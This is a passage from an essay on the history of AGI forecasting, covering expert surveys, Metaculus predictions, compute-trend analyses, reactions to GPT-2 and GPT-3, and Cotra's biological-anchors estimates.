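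In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They sent their questions to 549 people between November 2012 and May 2013, in the months after AlexNet's victory, and 170 answered. Replies came from 72 of 111 participants at two conferences on AGI, 43 of 88 at a conference on the philosophy of AI, 29 of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and 26 of about 250 members of the Greek AI association. People already committed to AGI thus supplied 42% of the answers, and the most cited researchers 17%.

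The first question was which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine. People could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked. These are some of the results:

| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms taken from brain research | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
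| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

Someone who held the scaling hypothesis would have ticked neural networks, hardware and datasets. The published totals don't show what share of respondents ticked all three, which could be anywhere from zero to 35.5%. Most who did probably ticked something else as well, since the average respondent chose between four and five options. More respondents ticked cognitive architectures, which join separate modules for things like memory and planning, than ticked any of the three. That result fits Branwen's weak scaling hypothesis better than the strong one.

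I would not rely on these numbers, however. Müller and Bostrom asked this question first to get people thinking before they gave a date, and wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance". Some people also seem to have answered carelessly. Nearly 18% chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only 1.2% later said that the chance of such a machine would never reach 10%.

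The median respondent gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2040, and the median among the most cited researchers was 2050. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches respondents selected and the dates they gave. The main difficulty with using dates as evidence about scaling is that a date alone doesn't show which theory a forecaster held. Moravec had arrived at the 2040s from the price of computers, while Legg had arrived at the 2020s believing that computers were already fast enough.

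People who reject the whole idea may also have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus declined to answer, calling the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, and got three more answers. These did not suggest that the majority who had not replied expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle the matter.

### The 2016 survey

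Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had a better sample in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In May and June 2016, a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, 352 of them (21%) replied. Respondents had fewer citations than non-respondents and had spent less time in the field (8.6 years on average, compared with 11.1). About 82% worked at universities and only 21% in industry, where the largest computers were.

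This time, high-level machine intelligence meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was an even chance of this within 45 years, or by 2061. Other respondents were asked when machines could do every occupation, and their combined forecast was 122 years. Taken literally, the two answers are inconsistent, because machines that can do every task can also do every job.

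AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller report by Grace's research group, shows how much the answers depended on the wording of the questions. The median estimate was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years, but a 0.01% chance that all occupations would be automated in the same period. Even a small change in the form of the question changed the answers. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% typically said in 40 years, while those asked for the chance within 40 years typically said 30%. The year in which experts are reported to expect AGI therefore depends partly on how the survey asked them.

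The respondents disagreed widely, but more than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher. The combined forecast of those who had studied in Asia was 44 years earlier than that of those who had studied in North America. If researchers misjudged their colleagues' opinions in 2016, we should be careful with later memories of what the whole field believed.

Only a minority of the machine-learning researchers surveyed expected a hard takeoff, in which machines far surpass people soon after matching them, though the minority was not negligible. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, about the same as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Grace and colleagues also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over research and makes technological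 progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Half of the respondents thought the argument unlikely to be correct and 29% thought it likely.

### Hardware, data and ideas

The 2016 survey included something close to a question about what caused AI progress. Respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made if one input had grown more slowly over the previous ten years. Each person got three of the question's five versions, so each version has only 59 to 71 answers.

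The median respondent thought AI would have made 50% less progress if the cost of hardware had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold, and also 50% less if algorithms had improved half as much. The median estimates were 40% less progress with half the effort on training data, 40% less with half the funding, and 30% less with half the researchers' effort.

In 2016, machine-learning researchers gave hardware as much credit as algorithms, and data nearly as much. Irpan had started from the same 50-50 split between hardware and software before Dota changed his mind. The first of the four claims, that more data and compute help, was evidently common, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field thought only ideas mattered.

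The answers aren't evidence for or against the fourth claim, that this is the main way to reach AGI. They concern the years from 2006 to 2016, and someone could believe that slow computers had held AI back until about 2012 but that only the right algorithm was still missing. The numbers are also odd. If progress were the sum of a hardware part, an algorithm part and a data part, halving all three would halve the total, so the three losses should add up to 50%, but the medians add up to 140%. Perhaps respondents thought that each input is worth little without the others, which is plausible. They may also have read the word "half" in the question and written down something near 50.

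Seventy-four respondents answered a free-text question about which misunderstandings of AI research made people worry about it. Thirteen said that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress, and two said that people overestimate it.

### Tasks that limit the data

Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would manage 32 narrower tasks. Several of these limit how much data a machine may learn from, and the descriptions of four cite an early version of the paper by Lake's group on machines that learn and think like people. The table compares some of these data-limited tasks with tasks that have no such limit.

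| Task | Years from 2016 until an even chance |
|---|---|
| Beat novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 6.6 |
| Write code for simple algorithms from a description and examples | 8.2 |
| Recognise a new kind of object after one labelled picture | 9.4 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 9.6 |
| Play a randomly chosen computer game like a novice within 10 minutes | 12.4 |
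| Beat the best Go players after no more games than they have played | 17.6 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, including thinking them up | 43.4 |

The researchers expected machines to learn from little data long before they could do serious mathematics. Their mathematics forecast was badly wrong. By 2026 AI had proved several long-standing open theorems, more than 30 years before the researchers expected it to produce publishable work. Their forecast for learning an unfamiliar computer game looks much better. The task description allowed training on other games first, and in 2026 GPT-6 Astra learned the small games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the median person. The Go task allowed only about 50,000 games, the description's figure for Lee Sedol's career, whereas AlphaGo Zero had used a hundred times as many.

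None of the 32 tasks was about a single model that learns from raw text and can then write essays, translate and program, so the survey doesn't measure how many researchers expected one. It does show that when specialists drew up a long list of achievements to forecast in 2016, they thought of learning Go from few games but not of a model like GPT-3.

A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability someone gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, calculated a score of 0.21 for the median expert. The experts had expected nine of the tasks to be feasible by March 2023, and Levermore counted ten that were. If they had predicted that everything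 would happen 1.5 times sooner or 1.5 times later, they would have scored worse than 0.25.

The experts' dates were thus about right on average, with errors in both directions. They were 90% sure that AI would have beaten people at Angry Birds by then, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that it had not. AI Impacts' *Atari early* argues that playing all the Atari games had probably become feasible by April 2020, although the median respondent had given this only a 10% chance by 2021. In March 2023, a forecast that AI would be able to do research mathematics in 2059 still looked sensible, so the good score is weak evidence about the accuracy of the long-range forecasts.

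### Brundage grades himself

Miles Brundage, who had extrapolated AlphaGo's strength from its hardware, made unusually specific forecasts and then checked them in public. In spring 2016 he extended the trend in past Atari results and predicted that the best median score would be between 190% and 250% of a professional tester's by the end of the year. Two DeepMind papers then reported scores in that range, one near the bottom and one near the top. In January 2017 he published a longer list of forecasts, which he graded a year later.

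| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score between 300% and 500% | 80% | True |
| Best median Atari score between 400% and 500% | 60% | True |
| Best mean Atari score between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | True |
| An agent matches the 2016 agent A3C on Atari with 5% of the data | 70% | True |
| Superhuman scores in Labyrinth, DeepMind's set of 3D tasks | 60% | True |
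| No person defeats AlphaGo | 90% | True |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True |
| Superhuman play in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False |
| An impressive result in transfer learning | 70% | False |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False |
| Deep learning in one of the top three StarCraft programs | 60% | False |

In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) calculated a Brier score of 0.22 and called it barely better than chance. The published sum includes a twelfth term, apparently a minor forecast that Brundage had decided not to count. Without that term, the score is 0.21, the same as the median expert's in the 2016 survey.

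The Atari forecasts are the most interesting, because they came true through a system that used far more computing power and far more frames of play than earlier agents. That system, Ape-X, reached a median score of 434%. Rainbow, the best agent with resources comparable to those of 2016, reached 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist who helped with the grading, said that comparing Ape-X with its predecessors was more a matter of "measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers". If the agents had been compared at equal compute, he would have marked all three score forecasts false, and the overall Brier score would have been 0.30, worse than guessing.

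Brundage had extrapolated a trend without asking what caused it, which was in large part compute. This method predicted scores well, but it obscured the evidence for scaling by plotting progress against dates. Brundage also noticed, more broadly, that forecasts from numerical trends had done well, while those based on bullish experts or fashionable topics had done badly. All four errors overestimated progress. One concerned transfer learning, an ability OpenAI was trying to develop through games at the time.

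Brundage was also one of the few forecasters to draw on Baidu's measurements soon after they appeared. He suggested that speech recognition might keep improving predictably up to a few hundred thousand hours of recordings, when the largest datasets had about 20,000, and considered basing later forecasts on Baidu's method. He was applying the second claim, that the gains follow a predictable curve, to the right kind of problem. In 2022 OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours.

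Eight of the eleven forecasts concern games. Language appears only in Brundage's description of a world without human-level AI, which says that "fluent all-purpose natural language will still not have been achieved". In February 2016 he had wondered whether anyone should be surprised if Google soon announced a highly competent assistant trained on its massive datasets. He found the question difficult to answer and did not give a numerical forecast.

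### Language models and the Metaculus dates

Numerical forecasts about language models from before 2020 are rare. "Beyond Human-Level Accuracy" (2019), by Joel Hestness and two colleagues at Baidu, is the nearest thing to one. They used their learning curves to estimate that reaching ambitious accuracy targets in language, speech and vision would require datasets 33 to 971 times larger and models 6.6 to 456 times larger. The estimates don't cover when anyone would scale up that far, or what a language model that reached its target would be able to do.

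Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to submit one, opened a question about AGI on 18 January 2020, a few days before OpenAI published its scaling laws. The question is now called *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), but an earlier title referred to the first "Artificial General Intelligence system". A single system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT college entrance exam, and explore all the rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Its training may include fewer than ten SAT exams and less than 100 hours of playing the game. Two of the four conditions limit the data, which suggests that in early 2020 it still seemed natural to include learning from little data in the definition of AGI.

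In August 2020, three months after GPT-3, the community's median date was 2032. By October 2021 it had gone back to 2047, and in spring 2022, after Google presented its large language model PaLM, it was 2036. The number of forecasters had grown by about a quarter in the month before that last change, so newcomers may have caused part of it. Even so, such large swings within two years show that GPT-3 had not settled the question for people who followed AI closely enough to make forecasts about it.

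A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August and requires, among other things, that the system can assemble a complicated model car. The forecasts changed most with GPT-4 in 2023. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the date for the stricter question was then October 2031, compared with mid-2057 a year earlier. The date has since moved slightly later, to July 2033, according to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026).

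### How far expectations have moved

The best way to measure a change of opinion is to compare answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019, just before GPT-3, and published the results as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). But they reworded so many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, that AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against direct comparison. Grace's group kept the wording almost unchanged when it repeated its own survey in 2022 and 2023.

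| Survey | What machines must do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| The same question, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| The same question, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |

Between 2016 and 2022, when GPT-2 and GPT-3 were released, the forecast date moved by one year. Over the next year, which included the release of ChatGPT, it moved by 13. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, so the samples differ somewhat, but the contrast is still large enough to matter. Most machine-learning researchers evidently did not take GPT-3 as a reason to expect AGI much sooner. The wording of the question also still affected the answers. *The case for AGI by 2030* cites an expert survey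 whose median date for automating all human jobs was 2116.

The newest large survey comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed the same people repeatedly since June 2025. They answer more carefully than most, taking a median of 44 minutes per survey according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), while Grace and colleagues designed their survey to take 12 minutes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

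The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The experts' median date, assuming this happens, was 2050. Superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, said 2047.

Experts' forecasts from 2026 are very hard to compare with those of the most cited researchers in 2013, because the questions described different capabilities. Müller and Bostrom asked about a typical person in most professions, while the new panel's question concerned the best tenth in every office job. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving complains that forecasters rarely specify precisely which capability they are dating. Taken at face value, the experts in 2026 expected AGI no sooner than the researchers had in 2013. They may even have expected it later, because the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree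 by 2100. With that chance included, an unconditional probability of 50% corresponds to a conditional probability of 62.5%. The experts' conditional probability rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

Superforecasters do seem to have changed their forecasts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* applied Ajeya Cotra's model of how much compute AGI needs to forecasts from a 2022 tournament, and estimated that AGI would arrive in 2060 based on superforecasters' answers and 2046 based on experts'. This is again a different method, though, and the superforecasters' range was 2035 to 2120.

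The panel's short-range forecasts are easier to check. One was for how long a software task the best AI system could complete 80% of the time, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

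## What companies spent, and how GPT-2 and GPT-3 were received

Spending can be better evidence of what people expected than survey answers, because a company has to pay for every network it trains, while a forecaster loses nothing by giving a wrong date. If researchers had widely expected scaling to lead to AGI, the companies with the most chips should have tried it early, and GPT-3 should have surprised few people. Both tests are imperfect, because a company may believe an idea and still see no product in it, and it is hard to verify people's claims that they weren't surprised.

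### OpenAI's measure of compute

In May 2018, a month before GPT-1, OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Its main chart shows a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

OpenAI had two ways to estimate the compute behind a result. If a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations per training example and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed, the days of training, and a guess at how much of the rated speed they reached, usually a third. AlexNet, for example, ran on two graphics cards, each rated at 0.00158 petaflop/s, for about five and a half days:

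2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days.

Counting the operations gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, so the methods agree well here. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, over 300,000 times as much, which is about 18 doublings in 61 months.

OpenAI aimed to get each figure right to within a factor of two or three, and errors of that size hardly matter against a factor of 300,000. The choice of systems matters more, because OpenAI picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. The chart therefore tracks the projects that used the most compute rather than typical research. An appendix lists important results that needed little compute, including the original transformer, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero took. A reader in 2018 could have used the same article to argue that the best ideas need little compute.

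Better chips explain only part of the growth. According to OpenAI, the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI cautioned against being confident that this growth would soon end, and advised readers to prepare for systems far more capable than those of the time. It also wrote that in many fields more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance". This statement contains the first of the four claims and a loose form of the second. OpenAI did not suggest in the article that predicting text would produce general abilities, and the system at the top of its chart played Go.

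### Could anyone afford it?

Two months later Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long anyone could pay for such growth. The largest runs were growing about tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary experiments. At that rate the largest run would cost $20 billion, roughly a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of the American economy, in five or six years. Greg Brockman had recently told a committee of Congress that OpenAI expected the trend to last another five years with existing types of hardware, which Carey called a bold prediction.

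Carey was right to doubt that the trend would last, but it ended long before budgets would have forced it to. If it had continued from October 2017 to May 2020, the largest run would have used about a million petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640, about a 280th of that. Companies stopped following the trend while their largest runs still cost millions of dollars, not billions.

Later researchers found slower growth in training compute than OpenAI had. Alex Lyzhov pointed out in 2021 that the largest training run had barely grown since AlphaGo Zero. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 notable systems, about eight times as many as OpenAI had used.

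| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | 2018 to 2020 | More than 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 2010 to 2022 | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest systems | Late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months |

Sevilla and colleagues think that OpenAI fitted one trend line to two different groups of systems. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, a few large companies trained systems that used about 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones. A line from the ordinary systems of 2012 to AlphaGo Zero is very steep because it includes this jump. Afterwards, compute grew more slowly for the largest systems than for ordinary ones. Sevilla and colleagues are not confident that there were two separate groups, and a single trend that slowed down would also fit their data fairly well.

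If they are right, companies became willing to spend unusually large sums on a single system around 2016, starting with systems that played games. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program of 2019, and $4.6 million for GPT-3. The AlphaGo Zero figure uses the price Google charged the public for its chips. Carey estimated that the final run cost Google itself about $3 million. GPT-3 used about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but DeepMind, a company related to Google, had already made a comparable investment in a program that played a board game.

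### The race to 17 billion parameters

Language models grew quickly after GPT-2, and OpenAI was not the only company enlarging them. Brown and colleagues list the steps that led to GPT-3:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | |
| Megatron-LM, September 2019 | Nvidia | 8 billion | 5.3 times |
| T5, October 2019 | Google | 11 billion | 1.4 times |
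| Turing-NLG, February 2020 | Microsoft | 17 billion | 1.5 times |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 10.3 times |

Within a year of GPT-2, three companies had built larger models. This is good evidence that specialists accepted the first claim, that more data and compute help. But after Nvidia's model, sizes grew only in small steps until OpenAI increased them tenfold at once.

Brown and colleagues had reason to expect the loss to keep falling as models grew, since some of them had measured that trend. They had less reason to expect the model to learn tasks from its prompt. GPT-2 had done poorly without task-specific training, answering only 4% of one set of questions correctly. Brown and colleagues argued that if a model stores many skills in its parameters, its ability to learn tasks from a prompt might improve with size as strongly as its loss did, and they described GPT-3 as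 a test of that hypothesis.

### Why Google did not build GPT-3 first

Google's researchers had invented the transformer, and the company designed its own training chips. It spent $16.6 billion on research and development in 2017, according to Carey. The estimated price of training GPT-3 was less than 0.03% of that, so cost alone is a poor explanation. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that Google's whole T5 project may have used $10 million of computing at cloud prices, more than twice the estimate for GPT-3's training run. Much of T5's compute was used to compare training methods on smaller models.

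Engineering was a more serious obstacle. A model of GPT-3's size does not fit on one chip, so engineers must divide it among many and keep them all busy. Mistakes are also expensive. When a bug left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, OpenAI could not afford to train the model again. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports on an October 2020 discussion among researchers in which one participant compared such projects to large particle accelerator experiments, because they need many people with different skills. But Google had more people with those skills than OpenAI did, and it had just trained T5.

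In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argues that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people to build a GPT-3 but didn't because they lacked the belief in scaling held by Sutskever and Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's head of research. Branwen quotes Sutskever as saying that a laboratory needed data, compute and the "conviction" that combining them would work. As evidence, Branwen cites the contempt for scaling among researchers on Twitter, and the fact that by 26 October 2020, five months after GPT-3, nobody had published a comparable model larger than Turing-NLG.

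Both pieces of evidence are thin. People who post on Twitter don't decide how Google uses its chips, and laboratories often publish results long after training a model. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) dates the training of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, to November and December 2020. DeepMind was about to begin a run larger than GPT-3's when Branwen noted that nobody had responded, and it published the results a year later. We don't know whether GPT-3 changed minds at DeepMind or the work had already begun, but an observer could not have inferred DeepMind's beliefs from its silence.

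Branwen also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which Google had made very large. In these models, a small network sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, so most of the parameters aren't used for any given token. In January 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google, including Hinton, described language models of this type with up to 137 billion parameters. In June 2020, a month after GPT-3, Google presented GShard, which had 600 billion parameters and translated 100 languages into English. Branwen sets GShard aside in a footnote, on the grounds that such parameters take little compute and probably don't learn the same things as those of a model that uses all of them for every token.

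This is fair as a comparison of abilities, since GShard could translate but nobody could give it a new task in a prompt. But GShard deserves more weight as evidence of what Google believed. Google was willing to build enormous networks, and it chose a design that kept them cheap to run and a task, translation, that it already offered to the public. Branwen gives this practical outlook as a second explanation, calling Google Brain too focused on the short term for expensive speculation.

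This second explanation fits the record better than a general disbelief in scale. Google scaled up translation, where it could expect a better product, and DeepMind scaled up Go and StarCraft, where it could expect to win. Before May 2020, nobody could say what use a text predictor with 175 billion parameters would have. Google's researchers could accept that a larger model would have a lower loss and still see no reason to build one, unless they also believed the third claim, that a model trained to predict broad data gains abilities nobody trained it for.

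As Branwen points out, OpenAI could not have beaten DeepMind with DeepMind's own methods, because it had neither the staff nor a parent company with Google's income. It therefore had less to lose than other laboratories, and more reason to bet on an unlikely idea that they were neglecting.

### Microsoft's investment

OpenAI needed money for computers, so in March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, it created a company that could take investments. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI received $500 million of credits for Microsoft's cloud. Those credits would pay for more than 100 training runs like GPT-3's, at $4.6 million each.

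Microsoft's investment is weaker evidence of belief in scaling than its size suggests. Credits cost Microsoft less than their face value, and the deal brought its cloud business a prominent customer with extreme demands, which it could have wanted whatever it thought about AGI. Its announcement of Turing-NLG seven months later shows that it took larger language models seriously, but that model was only one and a half times the size of Google's.

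### "A disappointing paper"

OpenAI at first released only a small version of GPT-2, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. Much of the public argument in 2019 was about whether withholding the full model was responsible or a publicity stunt. OpenAI released it that November.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who worked with language models and had built a chatbot on GPT-2, thought it was arguably a fundamental advance. It had shown what much larger transformers could do when people didn't know. GPT-3 arrived at the end of May 2020 without a blog post from OpenAI, and within days nostalgebraist had written "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". The post makes several complaints:

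- GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2. By now everyone knew that larger transformers worked better, so another one was no longer a discovery.
- On a standard set of language tests, one example helped GPT-3, but further examples added little. This did not look like a model learning as it went along.
- In the arithmetic tests, the model saw 50 solved sums before each question. Anyone who can add learns nothing from the fiftieth sum that the first 49 didn't show, so the test could not reveal what the examples were for.
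- Brown and colleagues had treated their most interesting result, the correct use of invented words, as a side issue and tried it only six times.

(Not every disappointed reader was judging the model. One contributor to a forum for machine-learning students complained in *GPT-3 paper review* that the paper did not explain how OpenAI had divided the training among its chips.)

The most popular reply to nostalgebraist came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about AI forecasting. Kokotajlo argued that the GPT-2 paper had predicted larger versions would become more impressive and more general, and that OpenAI had now confirmed this. Another commenter asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters. Nostalgebraist replied that it would score better than earlier models, "as a simple extrapolation", but still worse than models trained for each task. Nostalgebraist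 also expected that, in practice, spending a few days preparing examples for ordinary training would always work better than a clever prompt.

Nostalgebraist was not surprised that scaling continued. Like the critics who discussed the LAMBADA scores a few months earlier, nostalgebraist accepted the first two claims but doubted that they led to anything important. So people who were unimpressed by GPT-3 had not necessarily expected scaling to stop, and those who reacted calmly may not have expected its new abilities.

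A second essay by the same author, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), locates the disagreement more exactly. It divides the case for reaching AGI through language models into four steps:

1. The loss will keep falling as companies add compute and data.
2. It may fall all the way to the limit set by the randomness of text itself.
3. A model that predicted text that well would need a large share of all human abilities.
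4. Models become noticeably smarter within an amount of compute that someone can afford.

The first three steps could be true while the fourth was false. If noticeable gains required scaling up by 100 more factors of ten instead of one, no company would ever see them. The only evidence for the fourth step was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist doubted even this. On many tests, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt had done about as well as BERT-Large, a Google model one five-hundredth its size that had been trained on the task in the ordinary way. Perhaps the small model already had the abilities, and the larger one just made them easier to bring out with a prompt.

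This objection was serious because a model's performance on a prompt depends both on whether it can do the task and on whether it has understood which task the user wants. Nostalgebraist also predicted that future language models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. That forecast has failed. By 2026 language models had proved long-standing open theorems, though reinforcement learning after pretraining contributed a good deal. Nostalgebraist had already withdrawn some of the essay's claims when publishing it, and explained that "disappointing" referred to the paper, not the model.

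The mood changed once people could try GPT-3 for themselves. By July 2020 its output had caused so much excitement that Altman publicly called the hype "way too much" (reported by the *Independent*, quoted in Mind Matters 2020). He added that the model "sometimes makes very silly mistakes". Researchers at the October discussion found it remarkable that such abilities had come merely from a larger model and more data, and several expected still larger models to get better at learning from a few examples. Their reaction suggests that they had not expected these abilities, though they may have been more impressed than most, since OpenAI had helped to organise the meeting.

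### Branwen's believers and doubters

The most influential account of who foresaw this is Branwen's. A first version appeared in the newsletter *May 2020 News* (2020), and Branwen kept adding to it, including remarks from October and December 2020 and later. The essay is openly partisan, and at one point Branwen writes, "all honor to the fanatics, shame and humiliation to the critics!"

Branwen writes that nobody in 2010 would have predicted the following decade except a few "diehard connectionists", and names Moravec, Sutskever, Legg, Amodei and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks with memory. The first three expected computing power to transform AI, but Moravec doubted that robots would use neural networks, Legg thought in 2009 that the right algorithms were still missing, and Sutskever was looking to self-play as late as 2018. Branwen also chose the names in hindsight and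 does not count the people who trusted in faster computers and were wrong. The list is a reasonable record of who took compute seriously, but it does not show who foresaw GPT-3. Elsewhere in the essay, Branwen reports finding nobody who predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear at its size.

Branwen's admission of earlier doubts is more valuable than the list. Branwen first became interested in AI between 2004 and 2010, and was then highly sceptical of scaling. Even in 2020, Branwen expected the next GPT to have closer to 100 billion parameters, and thought that results from Turing-NLG and similar models suggested the curves were beginning to bend. An advocate of scaling has reason to claim foresight, so this admission is easy to believe. Few people outside the laboratories followed large models as closely, and probably few of them were better prepared.

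Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen wrote that the consensus when GPT-3 came out had been disappointment. Half a year after the release, by Branwen's account, the GPT-3 paper had won a best-paper award and researchers were explaining that they "had predicted it all along". Branwen names none of these researchers. The main example of the consensus is a post by nostalgebraist, and the most popular comment on that post disagreed with it. The award also suggests that the field recognised the result fairly quickly.

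Some of those researchers may have been telling the truth. Anyone who had read the scaling laws published in January 2020 could have predicted GPT-3's loss quite accurately by simple extrapolation. It was harder to predict that the model would do three-digit arithmetic or learn a task from its prompt, and anyone who claims to have done so should be able to produce a written record of the prediction. Branwen remarked in December 2020 that almost no researcher would say publicly what a trillion-parameter model would be able to do.

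Branwen's own forecasts were worst where they concerned the doubters. The 2020 essay calls it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". The figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) show how soon they did:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training compute compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
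| Gopher, December 2021 | DeepMind | 280 billion | 1.7 times |
| LaMDA, January 2022 | Google | 137 billion | 1.8 times |
| PaLM, April 2022 | Google | 540 billion | 8 times |

In 2022 Branwen predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use such models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and its rivals hurried to release their own chatbots. Branwen later called this the essay's most important wrong prediction. Branwen had also described Google and DeepMind as too "deeply philosophically wrong" to try to overtake OpenAI before it was too late. Both trained models larger than GPT-3 within two years, so any doubts they had about scaling did not last long after they saw a result.

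## What AGI from little data would have implied

Companies would not have needed to race to build larger models after GPT-3 if a machine could learn from as little experience as a child does. People who wrote about the risks of AI had considered this possibility for years, and many concluded that a small group might build AGI with almost no warning. That conclusion depends on how much computation it takes to learn like a child.

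### A lifetime of computation

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied the brain's speed by the time a person spends learning. She allowed a billion seconds, about 32 years, for someone to go from birth to peak productivity. For the brain's speed she used about 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times Moravec's estimate. As Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors* (2022), she could draw on a report by Joe Carlsmith, who also worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. One lifetime of learning then takes

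10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations.

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, or a third of the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. If that training cost $4.6 million, a whole lifetime's computation would have cost about $15 million, which many companies could have paid in 2020.

GPT-3 was not AGI, and the same figures show how it differed from a person. By Cotra's calculation, its training text would take about 100 lifetimes to read at human speed. But GPT-3 did only about 3 trillion operations for each second of that reading, a three-hundredth of the brain's rate. A learner that matched the brain's rate and had one lifetime of experience would have needed only three times as much total compute as GPT-3.

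This is why some people thought there was a hardware overhang, with only the algorithm missing. An overhang makes the eventual discovery more dramatic because chips keep getting faster and companies keep buying them while researchers look for the algorithm, and whoever finds it can use all that hardware at once. If a computer completes a lifetime's worth of training in 140 days, it must do about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is enough to run 80 copies of the system at human speed once training is over.

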